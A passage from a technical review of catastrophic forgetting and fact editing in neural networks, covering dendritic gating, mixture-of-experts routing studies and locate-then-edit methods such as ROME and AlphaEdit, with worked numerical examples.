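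Eren Sezener and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 with dendritic gated networks, in which the input sets the gates through fixed, random dendritic weights. This removes the need for labels and keeps the gates stable, but similar inputs tend to open similar gates even when they need different answers. Each network makes only a yes-or-no decision, so recognising ten digits takes ten networks.

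| Method | What sets the gates | Task label in training | Task label at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent gating | A fixed subset of neurons for each task | Yes | Yes |
| Active dendrites, on digits | Learned segments that receive an average image | Optional | No |
| Dendritic gated networks | Fixed random weights applied to the input | No | No |
| Dendritic branch gating | The task number, which sets the strength of each branch | Yes | Yes |

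Iyer and colleagues reported that active dendrites did better than context-dependent gating alone when there were many tasks. When both used synaptic intelligence, context-dependent gating did slightly better. Sezener and colleagues tested at most ten shuffles and used a different measure, so their results can't be compared directly with these.

The last row of the table shows a more recent method from *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Each branch has its own incoming weights, which makes the network closer to the biological proposal than the active dendrites unit is. Huang, Fang and colleagues tested three kinds of gate on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. The first opened a single branch per neuron for each task, the second used a sparse random pattern, and the third learned a strength for every branch.

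When each neuron had 50 branches, with one open for each task, learning new tasks didn't lower accuracy on old ones, and average accuracy was higher than with context-dependent gating. This follows largely from the design, since each of the 50 tasks had its own branch in every neuron. With five branches, ten tasks shared each one, and the network forgot earlier tasks. Sparse random gates worked better than single open branches when there were ten branches or fewer, perhaps because tasks that shared one branch could still differ in others.

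The learned gates, which left many branches partly open, didn't reduce forgetting on permuted MNIST. With 25 branches or fewer, the network did worse than one made of ordinary spiking neurons. A training procedure that learns its own gates may therefore produce gates that overlap too much, because the loss on the current task doesn't penalize forgetting earlier tasks.

Huang and colleagues also tested deeper networks on photographs, using ten tasks from CIFAR-100 and 20 from TinyImageNet. Sparse branch gating helped again, and this time the learned gates did too. Context-dependent gating did poorly on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons it silences, which leaves too little capacity for each task. The best argument in these experiments for gating branches instead of whole neurons is that closing some of a neuron's branches removes less capacity.

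### Contexts that separate tasks

Whether gating works depends on the tasks. Damle, Lokam and Goyal (2024), in *How Do Active Dendrite Networks Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained active dendrites networks on sequences of two kinds of small math problems. In a sparse parity task, the network determines whether the number of ones at a few chosen positions in a string of bits is odd or even. In a modular addition task, it finds the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. The networks forgot less on sparse parity but not on modular addition.

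On sparse parity, uncorrelated context vectors helped the network form distinct subnetworks for different tasks. The gradient for the segments makes this likely. A training step in context c changes a segment's weights by a multiple of c, so the segment's response in another context c′ changes in proportion to c·c′. If the two vectors are uncorrelated, this product is zero, and learning a gate for one task leaves the gate for the other unchanged. If both vectors have length 1 and their product is 0.9, 90% of the change carries over.

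Damle and colleagues also looked at the correlation between tasks to explain the difference between the two kinds of problem. Parities of different sets of positions are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1 and 3 only when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is true of half of all strings. Two modular additions can be much more alike. The sum of 4 and 5, for instance, is 9 both modulo 12 and modulo 13.

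If this explanation is right, gating works best on largely unrelated tasks. That would make it less suited to editing, because the questions about Berg and Holm would probably produce similar context vectors. But the study was a short workshop paper on artificial problems, and correlation may not be the only relevant difference between parity and addition.

A strong context signal seems to reduce forgetting. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compares eight methods on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns the digits a few at a time. It measures how much information about the context can reach the parameters that the network uses for prediction. Methods with no pathway for this information, including synaptic intelligence, forgot substantially, while methods with a strong pathway did not forget at all. These include hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network from the context.

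But a context signal doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a network that learns from rewards and uses a task code to control inhibition on each neuron's branches. When trained with gradients, this network forgot earlier tasks almost completely, even with the task code. When only the final readout learned, a measure of forgetting stayed below 0.01. Training by comparing two steady states of the dendrites improved accuracy on each task while keeping most of this protection against forgetting. With this method, the balance between learning and remembering depended on how each synapse limited its own changes.

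One plausible reason for the failure with gradients is that the gates still overlapped somewhat, so small side effects added up over many steps, as in the calculation for Berg and Holm. Low gate overlap is the first of the four conditions for low interference, and the overlap may need to be lower than expected if training runs for thousands of steps.

Small benchmarks can also make a biological idea look better than it is. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, Aryal (2026) added temporary links between artificial units, inspired by the thin tubes that connect the dendrites of neighbouring neurons. The links spread information about how strongly to protect each unit's weights. Random links raised accuracy on 20 permuted MNIST tasks by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the biologically motivated version, which linked units that were active together, gave no significant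 gain.

The random links helped simply by pulling noisy estimates of each unit's importance towards the layer average, and a one-line formula without links gave the same gain. On a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks, the formula slightly reduced accuracy. Few studies of gated dendrites include a control this strict, though these results do not show that gated dendrites work for a different reason than their designers think.

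### Dendrites as carriers of error signals

Dendritic compartments may also serve a different purpose by giving each synapse the information it needs to reduce the network's errors. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that work this way. A neuron with separate compartments might get this information locally, whereas backpropagation has to send it back through the network.

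The simplest model in the review has one dendritic compartment and a cell body. The dendrite receives ordinary inputs, while the cell body also receives a teaching signal that pushes it towards the correct activity. The dendritic synapses then change according to:

Δw ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] r

Here u is the voltage at the cell body, v* is the voltage that the dendrite alone would produce there, φ converts a voltage into a firing rate, and r is the firing rate of the input neuron. If the dendrite alone would make the neuron fire 5 times per second, but the teaching signal raises this to 8, the error is 3. A synapse whose input fires 10 times per second then strengthens in proportion to 3 × 10 = 30, and one with a silent input doesn't change. Once the dendrite produces a rate of 8 by itself, the error is zero and learning stops.

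Later models extend this to networks with several layers by adding a third compartment for the error. This compartment receives excitation from neurons in a higher area and inhibition from local interneurons, which learn to predict the signals from the higher area. When the prediction is right, excitation and inhibition cancel and the compartment stays inactive. A teaching signal in the higher area disrupts this balance, and the remaining signal in the compartment represents that neuron's share of the error. If errors are small and the forward and backward connections match, the resulting weight changes approximate those of backpropagation.

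These assumptions are demanding because the inhibition has to match the excitation closely, at least on average, and the inputs must change slowly or the network needs time to settle. Von Hünerbein and colleagues add that it is unclear whether this mechanism can carry useful errors across more than two areas.

Some of the evidence for separate storage fits this account equally well. In Brandalise and colleagues' recordings from area CA3, mossy fibre input helped trigger the local spikes that strengthened other synapses. The review treats the mossy fibres as a possible teacher, and cites an experiment in which inactivating their synapses impaired new spatial learning but not recall of what the animals already knew. A local spike may therefore be evidence that a synapse has received an instruction, but not that its branch stores one memory separately from others.

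The learning rule in these models is fully local, since each synapse uses only the voltages in its own neuron and the activity of its own input. Its effects can still spread across the whole network, because the error compartments deliver a teaching signal to neurons in every layer. Each active synapse that contributed to the error then changes, even if another memory depends on it.

A model that approximated backpropagation perfectly would change every weight by the same amount as backpropagation does. McCloskey and Cohen's network, trained this way, would forget its old sums as fast as it did with backpropagation. Models that approximate gradient descent more closely therefore reproduce its side effects more precisely, unless another mechanism closes the dendrites' gates.

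The two accounts also differ in how many compartments they require. A neuron needs two or three to carry an error, such as a cell body, a basal region and an apical region, which matches the large differences between regions that imaging has found in animals. It needs dozens of branches to keep dozens of memories apart, and the evidence for this finer division is weaker.

A neuron could use its dendrites both to carry an error signal that determines how a synapse changes and to gate whether it changes at all. Von Hünerbein and colleagues speculate that a more finely divided dendritic tree could apply the same error correction separately to different senses or contexts, and they cite the work of Wilmes and colleagues on inhibition that switches plasticity on and off along particular pathways. The experiments on unipolar neurons suggest that such a neuron needs the error signal as well as the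 gate. When a local rule broadcast the same error everywhere, each synapse received too weak a signal, and the network did no better than one whose neurons never learned.

### From whole tasks to single facts

The benchmarks in this literature measure how well a network retains whole tasks, most of them small. None of the networks described here processes language, and the largest classify small photographs. Averaging accuracy over tasks can also hide the kind of damage that matters in an edit. The test with 100 shuffles uses a million test images, so if learning one new item made 1,000 correct answers wrong, average accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

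A closer test would change one item within a task the network has already learned. For example, experimenters could teach the network that a particular style of seven now counts as a one, then check whether it still classifies the other sevens and the original ones correctly. All these images would share a context, so the context gate would be equally open for the edited images and for those that should stay the same. Only differences between their features, or a finer gate, could keep the change from spreading. None of the benchmark studies above reports such a test.

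A developer could supply finer contexts, such as one for each person in a language model's training text, and then change Berg's employer with only Berg's gates open. The edit would not affect answers about Holm if his gates were different. But the question "Who works at Calder Hospital?" names neither of them. If the gates respond only to the person named in a question, the model can't use the new fact to answer this one. If the hospital's name also opens gates, the edit to Berg can affect answers about everyone else who works there.

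A language model also isn't given the right label for each question. It has to infer the context from the text, token by token, and a single sentence may mention Berg, Holm and the hospital. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router does this, and researchers have tested what happens when new training changes the experts, the router or both.

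## Studies of mixture-of-experts models trained on one task after another

A router can help contain changes only if it sends inputs that should stay separate to different experts, and keeps doing so as training continues. Containment therefore depends on what the experts specialise in. If one group handled shipping and another handled medicine, a developer could hope to retrain the medical experts without changing the shipping experts. If the experts instead handled commas and prepositions, almost every text would use almost all of them.

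### Topics, word types and small tasks

Standard MoE models seem to be closer to the second case, but a different training method can move them towards the first. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained two models on the same trillion tokens. Both use about 1 billion of their 14 billion parameters for each token. Each MoE layer has 128 experts, one of which processes every token while the router chooses among the other 127. In the standard model, the router chooses experts for each token separately. In the other, called EMO, it first chooses a pool of experts for the whole document:

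1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. It averages them over the tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest, and picks each token's experts from this pool.

The method uses no subject labels. It relies on each document usually being about one subject, so documents on similar subjects can come to use similar pools. Wang and colleagues drew the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to 127, because a model trained with one pool size did badly with any other. The average pool therefore contained about 68 experts, just over half the total, and any two pools of 68 must have at least nine in common. The team also had to calculate load balancing over many documents, because calculating it over a few at a time, as developers often do, pushes the tokens of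 one document towards different experts.

To compare what the two routers respond to, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI model then described each cluster. The standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting, US politics, and film and music. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the research institute's announcement of the model, gives the example of an article about health. Nearly all of its tokens fall into the health cluster in EMO, while in the standard model the largest share falls into a cluster of possessives and definite articles, along with tokens from any other text containing "the" or "your".

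The team also compared average expert use across 24 subject areas of web pages, on a scale where 1 means that two subjects use the experts in the same proportions. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Early layers separated subjects poorly in both models. This comparison comes close to directly measuring gate overlap, the first of the four conditions for low interference. Overlap is high in the standard model, and EMO's training reduces it but does not eliminate it.

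EMO can also work with only some of its experts. For each subject in a benchmark of exam questions, the researchers ranked the experts by how much the router used them on a few examples, then kept only the top ones in each layer. With 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, compared with about 10 for the standard model. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. With all its experts, EMO scored 42.8% on the main exam benchmark, against 42.4% for the standard model. It scored slightly lower than the standard model on the other four sets of tests, such as 12.0% against 13.9% on school maths problems.

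These results concern the selective use of experts. They show that the discarded experts were hardly needed for biology, for example, but the remaining experts might also be important for chemistry. Retraining them for biology could then damage both. Wang and colleagues leave selective updating to future work, and Ai2 lists how to update modules without disrupting the full model as an open question. Pools based on subject matter would also be too coarse for many edits. Documents about Anna Berg and Jonas Holm would mostly be about the same shipping company, so they would probably use much the same experts.

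*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that each expert in a standard MoE model specialises in a small task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in a broad subject or a type of word. EMO's clusters depend on the router's probabilities, but Herbst and colleagues looked at what an expert adds to the residual stream, because an expert that the router has chosen may still output almost nothing. One language model described each of several hundred experts, and another checked the descriptions against new text.

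The two accounts may be partly compatible. Closing a LaTeX bracket involves one type of token and one type of document, and a cluster labelled "prepositions" could contain many narrower tasks. There is little reason under either account to expect separate experts for Berg and Holm. They would also share an expert in the construction by Nandakumar and colleagues.

Herbst and colleagues also studied neurons inside the experts, which bears on the second condition, low feature overlap. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons in a layer. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is largely dedicated to it. One neuron was often enough in MoE models but much less often in dense models, which have a single feed-forward layer in each block instead of experts. For example, OLMoE separated concepts more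 cleanly than a dense model with a similar total number of parameters. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, also separated them more cleanly than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

The comparison probably favors the experts somewhat. The team tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also took the best result from any expert in any layer. Even so, cleaner neurons should reduce interference between unrelated concepts that share an expert.

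Languages should be easy for a router to tell apart. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training OLMoE, which had been trained mostly on English, on 35 billion tokens divided evenly among seven languages. They expected the router to separate the languages, but the languages largely shared experts in the early and middle layers, and separation increased mainly in the final layers.

Even there, routing tracked shared vocabulary more closely than language family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their token vocabulary and use similar experts. English and Dutch are also related, but they share only about 9% and use different experts. Across all pairs, shared vocabulary and difference in routing had a moderate rank correlation of −0.56. Surface form therefore affects the choice of expert even where a broader category is available.

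### Forgetting despite sparse routing

Even if the gates overlap, sparse routing might reduce interference enough to prevent most forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks that a model learns one after another. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, classifying statements by the US central bank, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news.

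Unlike EMO or OLMoE, the standard mixture in this experiment adds experts to a dense model. Chen and colleagues froze the dense versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and attached four low-rank adapters to each linear part of the feed-forward layers, with a router that picks one adapter per token. The adapters are the experts, and training changes only them and the router.

The table gives each method's average score after the last task and its forgetting, which is the average drop in a task's score from just after the model learns it to the end of the sequence. Both are in percentage points.

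| Method | Forgetting, 0.6B | Final score, 0.6B | Forgetting, 8B | Final score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 19.0 | 29.5 | 7.3 | 54.0 |
| Adapters kept perpendicular to earlier ones, no router | 8.1 | 43.4 | 5.4 | 56.7 |
| Standard mixture of adapters | 11.2 | 37.8 | 5.5 | 55.1 |
| Mixture with head-wise routing | 4.5 | 46.7 | 5.1 | 56.9 |

The standard mixture forgot less than a single shared adapter, but it still forgot a lot and did no better than a router-free method that pushes new changes to be perpendicular to old ones. Freezing the attention weights largely met the fourth condition, protected shared parameters, but didn't prevent the forgetting, so the main cause must lie in the adapters and the router.

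Chen and colleagues blame mixed routes, which they trace to the merging of features by attention. To measure the mixing, they described each token by the subject area and stance of its text, how common the token is, and its position. For each expert, let p(c) be the share of its tokens from old tasks that have a particular combination c of these four features. The effective number of combinations is:

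N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

N is 1 if all the tokens have the same combination. It is 4 if four combinations are equally common, but only 1.9 if their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, because most tokens then have the same combination.

In the 0.6B model, N averaged well above 1 in every layer. After training on a new task, the loss on old tokens rose more for experts with a higher N. This is a correlation, so mixing may not be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues compared groups of experts that handled similar amounts of old text, but experts that receive many kinds of old token may also receive more new tokens, and so change more during training.

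The gradient measurements fit this explanation less well than Chen and colleagues suggest. Tokens with the same combination produced gradients that pointed in similar directions, while the average gradients for different combinations were almost perpendicular. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that one update can't suit many combinations at once. But by the interference formula, a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients leaves the other loss almost unchanged. Near-zero alignment is therefore a better explanation for the lack of benefit between combinations than for the harm. The harm could still come from individual tokens whose gradients conflict, or from gradients that change direction over many steps.

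The theorem behind their lower bound on forgetting also assumes much of the damage. It considers a single training step of size η and an expert whose old tokens have an effective number of combinations N. At most m combinations are safe from the step. For each of the others, the loss rises by at least κ with a probability of at least ρ. Let B be the largest change in loss that such a step could cause, given limits on the size of the gradient and how fast it changes. If N is greater than m, the expected rise in the expert's loss on old tokens is at least:

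(1 − √(m/N)) × (ρκ − (1 − ρ)B)

The first factor increases with mixing. With one safe combination, it is 0.5 when N is 4 and 0.75 when N is 16. The bound implies forgetting only if the second factor is positive, which is a demanding requirement. Since κ can't be larger than B, ρ must be above one half. If a typical harmful step does a tenth of the greatest possible damage, ρ must be above 91%. The theorem thus shows how mixing could spread damage that is already very likely for most combinations, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes damage that likely.

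Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy, head-wise routing, is better supported than the theorem, at least in the small model. Attention consists of several parallel parts, called heads, which gather different information. Head-wise routing splits the router's input into slices that correspond to heads. Each slice has its own router and four experts, and the layer adds up the results. Two tokens that are similar in one respect can then share an expert for that slice and use different experts for the others.

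Eight slices with a choice of four experts for each give 4⁸ = 65,536 possible routes. Having more routes could reduce forgetting by itself, so the team also tested a standard mixture with 26 experts, five of them active, which allows 65,780 combinations. The two networks had similar numbers of parameters. The standard mixture still forgot 9.3%, compared with 4.5% with head-wise routing, so most of the improvement came from something other than the number of routes.

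In the 8B model, head-wise routing reduced forgetting only from 5.5% to 5.1%. The order of the tasks can make a larger difference than this. In another order, forgetting was 18.3% with the standard mixture and 9.6% with head-wise routing. A larger model may need smaller changes to learn each task, which would leave less forgetting to prevent. The results give little reason to expect a large benefit in big models.

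The failure that Chen and colleagues describe is mainly gate overlap, in which dissimilar tokens activate the same expert. Finer gates can reduce this overlap, but only if they distinguish the right things. Slices based on heads, for instance, might separate subject matter from position in the text without separating one person from another.

### Changes in the router and in the experts

A router that separates tasks well at first may stop doing so as it learns. *SAME* examines this problem, called router drift, in LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The experts are adapters attached to a frozen dense model, as in the TRACE experiments, and the combined model learns eight tasks in sequence. The paper distinguishes router drift from expert drift, in which an expert's weights change so much that it no longer performs its earlier function.

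To isolate router drift, the experimenters froze the experts and the vectors that reach the router for the first task. They then replaced the router with versions saved after later tasks. Accuracy on the first task dropped by 0.8 points with the router from the second task and by up to 2.1 points with later ones. The old and new routing patterns still overlapped by more than 90%, so even fairly small changes in the router reduced accuracy. Router drift therefore violated the third condition, stable gates.

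A mixture of adapters without special protection lost 11.9 points on the first task over the whole sequence. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that misdirected inputs directly cause only a small part of the forgetting. A reverse test, which kept the experts from later stages and retrained only the router on the first task, supports this. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, so the experts themselves had lost something. Gate overlap was too high, since later tasks had changed experts that the first task needed.

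Stabilising the router during training nevertheless helped by far more than 2.1 points. Final accuracy on the first task rose from 62.0% to 71.4%, and average accuracy over all eight tasks rose from 50.6% to 61.3%. The gain was probably larger because the router not only chooses the experts that answer an old question but also determines, during training, which experts a new task will change. The isolation test removed this second effect by freezing the experts. A drifting router can therefore do most of its damage indirectly, by exposing experts to changes they would not otherwise have undergone.

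The stabilising method keeps a running summary of the router's past inputs and finds the directions in which they hardly vary. Changing the router along those directions barely affects its scores for old inputs. The method also allows changes in other directions but rescales them. Replacing this rescaling with a hard projection lowered average accuracy on another benchmark from 67.1% to 61.7%, perhaps because the projection restricted learning too much.

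Two further measures protect the experts. The first limits changes that would alter an expert's output on the kinds of input it has already processed, which raised the average from 61.3% to 65.9%. The second temporarily freezes experts that were important for earlier tasks but are little used by the current one, which raised the average to 66.8%.

Some of the apparent forgetting affected the format of answers more than their content. The first task expects a capital letter, such as "A". After training on the second task, which mostly has lower-case answers, 70.6% of the first-task predictions with the right content were marked wrong because of their letter case. The first-task score recovered after training on the third task, whose labels are often capitalised, although that task probably taught the model no science. For a developer, this is still a side effect, because the new training changed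 the output on unrelated questions. Experts that specialise by subject wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since every subject needs answers in some format.

*Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that old inputs can be sent to the wrong experts even when a developer tries to avoid expert drift by freezing the old experts and adding a new one for each task. A router turns its scores for the experts into shares that add up to 1. Suppose an image from an old task gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, for shares of 73% and 27%. If a third expert is added and also scores 2, the shares become 42%, 16% and 42%. The old experts and their scores have not changed, but 42% of the weight now goes to an expert trained on a different task.

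StaR-MoE trains the router to keep dividing old image classes among the experts as it did before. After the model learns a class, the method stores the average share given to each expert for that class, along with the mean and spread of the router's inputs. In later training, it generates artificial router inputs from these statistics and penalises the router if the resulting shares differ from the stored ones. The target share for every newer expert is zero. The penalty is heavier in layers where the current task has a stronger effect on the router. A separate term discourages the router from overloading a few experts, so that new tasks use the added capacity.

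Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining drift. If there are N old classes and the penalty is at most ξ, the total change in their routing shares, averaged over layers, is at most √(2Nξ). With 100 classes and a penalty of 0.01, the limit is about 1.4, or 0.014 per class on a scale where 2 would mean a complete change of experts. This limit applies to the artificial inputs, which may differ from real images, and a small change in shares could still alter the model's answer when two classes were nearly tied.

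In tests on images, the experts were again adapters on a frozen dense model. On a sequence of ten tasks, the routing penalty alone raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6%, and the full method reached 79.4%. On a harder set of images, the penalty raised it from 57.9% to 59.7%, and the full method reached 61.8%. Final accuracy covers old and new classes together, so some of the gain may come from learning the new ones better. By contrast, forgetting can be almost total in a toy network. In *MoB*, Vyas (2025) found that one with a learned gate ended at 19.5% accuracy on handwritten digits.

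These remedies resemble the solution in the theory by Li, Lin and colleagues, who had to freeze the router to keep the model from forgetting. StaR-MoE nearly freezes the router for old inputs while letting it learn to route new ones. This works if the model should keep giving the same answers to old inputs. After an edit, some of those answers should change, so the developer would have to decide which inputs the router may route differently.

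### From added adapters to pretrained experts

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from adapters attached to dense models, and most of the evidence on specialisation from models pretrained as MoE. The table lists the type of model behind each result and the condition to which the result is most directly relevant.

| Work | Pretrained as MoE? | Main problem | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | In the standard model, different subjects use the same experts | Low gate overlap |
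| Herbst and colleagues | Yes, with dense models for comparison | Some neurons respond to several concepts, though fewer than in dense models | Low feature overlap |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Yes | Training all the parameters damages languages learned earlier | Protected shared parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | No, adapters on a language model | Unlike tokens share an expert | Low gate overlap |
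| *SAME* | No, adapters on a vision-language model | The router changes, and later tasks alter old experts | Stable gates and low gate overlap |
| Guo and colleagues | No, adapters on an image model | New experts take a share of old inputs | Stable gates |

Pretrained experts could forget either more or less than added adapters. Adapters contain only what the model has learned since they were attached, and the frozen model underneath keeps its original weights. Pretrained experts hold much of the model's knowledge, so changing them risks more forgetting. However, OLMoE might forget less because it has 64 experts per layer and a router trained on trillions of tokens, while the standard mixture on TRACE had four adapters and a new router. The percentages for adapters may therefore be a poor guide to forgetting in a large MoE model.

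Khandelwal and colleagues provide some direct evidence about updating experts in a model pretrained as MoE. After OLMoE had been trained on seven languages, they adapted it to six more, including Catalan, Estonian and Marathi, with about 300 million tokens each. In the last two of the model's 16 layers, they trained only the routers and the experts that a related language used more than any other language did. For Catalan, the related language was Spanish. In another version, they also trained five experts per layer that all languages used heavily.

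The next table shows average accuracy across the six languages on a grammar test in which the model must prefer the correct one of two nearly identical sentences.

| What they trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before adaptation) | 76.9% |
| Random experts, as many as in the next row | 73.8% |
| Experts for the related language | 78.7% |
| The 20 experts per layer most specific to the related language | 77.7% |
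| Experts for the related language plus shared experts | 83.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

The choice of experts clearly mattered, because training random ones left the model worse than before. But experts that every language shares contributed much more than additional specialised ones. This makes an update harder to confine, because the parameters that were most useful for learning a new language were also ones whose change could affect all the old languages. The version with shared experts changed less than 2% of the model's parameters, but many texts could still depend on them.

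Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results on the new languages by training the whole model, but continuing for more than 800 million tokens caused catastrophic forgetting of the languages from the earlier stage. Training only the experts for the related language caused less forgetting. This is an encouraging result from a real MoE language model, but the restricted training also taught the model much less. After 300 million tokens, it had raised the grammar test score by about 2 points, compared with about 13 for training the whole model, and a method that learns less will usually forget less. A fairer comparison would stop both methods at the same accuracy on the new language and then measure the old ones.

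Working in the last two layers also limits routing shifts, because few components come after them for altered outputs to affect. The languages were most separated in the final layers. An update that had to change the early or middle layers would alter experts that the languages share much more.

In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues tried a modular update in EMO itself. They took out 32 experts, fine-tuned them as a separate model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset had done alone. One possible reason is that the router could again choose among the other experts, which hadn't adapted to the changes. The improvement shows that a developer can train some experts separately and still use them in the full model. To find out whether the update changed the model's answers on other subjects, someone would have to compare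 those answers before and after it.

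## Experiments that edit facts inside a trained model

Researchers who edit single facts make this comparison, at least on a list of control questions. Most use locate-then-edit methods, which calculate a change to a few chosen weight matrices instead of training the model on new text. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately.

### A feed-forward matrix as a memory

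A feed-forward layer turns a token's vector into a list of activations, k, then multiplies k by a weight matrix W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the residual stream. Locate-then-edit methods treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. In "Anna Berg works at", the key at the last token of the name would represent Berg, and the value might make the model more likely to predict "Norvik Shipping".

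Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a layer that seems to matter for recalling the fact.
2. Freeze the weights and search for an output vector v* that would make the model answer "Calder Hospital" if the layer produced it.
3. Change W so that Berg's key produces v*.

ROME, a method from 2022, does this for one fact at a time. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simple form of its update:

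Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

Adding Δ to W makes the output for k exactly v*. For any other key k′, the output changes by:

Δk′ = (v* − Wk) × (k·k′) / (k·k)

This is the feature overlap from the interference formula. With the same keys as before, (1, 0) for Berg and (0.6, 0.8) for Holm, Holm's output again moves 60% as far as Berg's. MEMIT, ROME's successor, can insert thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. Researchers now use ROME and MEMIT mainly as baselines.

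Many later editors start from a least-squares problem, which looks for the Δ that minimises:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to change, and those of V₁ are their new values. K₀ contains keys sampled from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. The first term rewards a successful edit, the second penalises changes to the outputs for K₀, and the third penalises large changes of any kind. λ sets the strength of the third penalty.

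### Scoring an edit

The most common test, COUNTERFACT, uses false edits, such as changing a model's answer for the owner of Bing Videos to Google, and scores them in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts. Specificity is the share of control prompts, about similar subjects, for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

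The controls for Bing Videos include OneDrive and Mojang Studios, which also belong to Microsoft. For Berg, the controls would be about other people who work at Norvik, so Jonas Holm would be ideal. Each score compares only two answers, so a model choosing at random would get about 50%.

A second test, ZsRE, scores answers more strictly, since the right answer must be the model's first choice. Its control questions are unrelated to the edit, such as who played a character's father in a film.

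### Updates that vanish on stored keys

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, turns the penalty on K₀ into a constraint. It calculates a projector P, a matrix that removes from any vector the directions occupied by the keys in K₀, so that PK₀ = 0. The editor then applies ΔP instead of Δ. *MuEdit* (2026) shows in one line why the stored outputs stay the same:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

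In the Berg and Holm example, suppose K₀ contains only Holm's key, (0.6, 0.8). The direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6), and projecting Berg's key onto that direction gives (0.64, −0.48). An update built from this projected key can still make the full change to Berg's output while leaving Holm's unchanged.

The projection also shortens Berg's key, so the update has to be 25% larger to have the same effect. A third employee with the key (0.8, −0.6), who is not in K₀, would move 80% as far as Berg without the projection and 125% as far with it. The more alike Berg's and Holm's keys are, the larger the update has to be. If their dot product were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the update would have to be about seven times as large as without the projection.

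The guarantee also covers only the keys in K₀ and the output of the edited matrix. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that editors estimate the protected directions from a finite sample, so some of each edit leaks through, and the leaks add up over many edits. In practice, AlphaEdit protects only directions in which the strength of the sampled keys exceeds a threshold.

It is doubtful that the projection does much in ordinary dense models. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projector left nearly every update almost unchanged. Switching it off made little difference to efficacy, generalisation or specificity, whereas raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 turned a collapse into good scores on all three. Lowering the threshold so that the projector removed more directions improved specificity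 but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation.

Much of AlphaEdit's protection in that model therefore came from keeping the changes small. Yang and colleagues' own editor refines this by more heavily penalizing changes to weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its specificity was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for the same editor with a uniform penalty. The gains are modest, but they did not require removing any direction from the update.

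### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The first step of the procedure assumes that an editor should change the model where it stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The study located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt until the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies internal vectors from an undisturbed run into the noisy one. If this restores the right answer, those vectors probably carried the information.

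ROME's success at a layer was almost unrelated to whether tracing found the fact there, although the two should be linked if location mattered. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer tested, even for facts that tracing had placed elsewhere.

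This is likely because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer that never stored Berg's employer can still add a vector that outweighs what the other layers contribute. An edit may therefore override a stored fact without replacing it.

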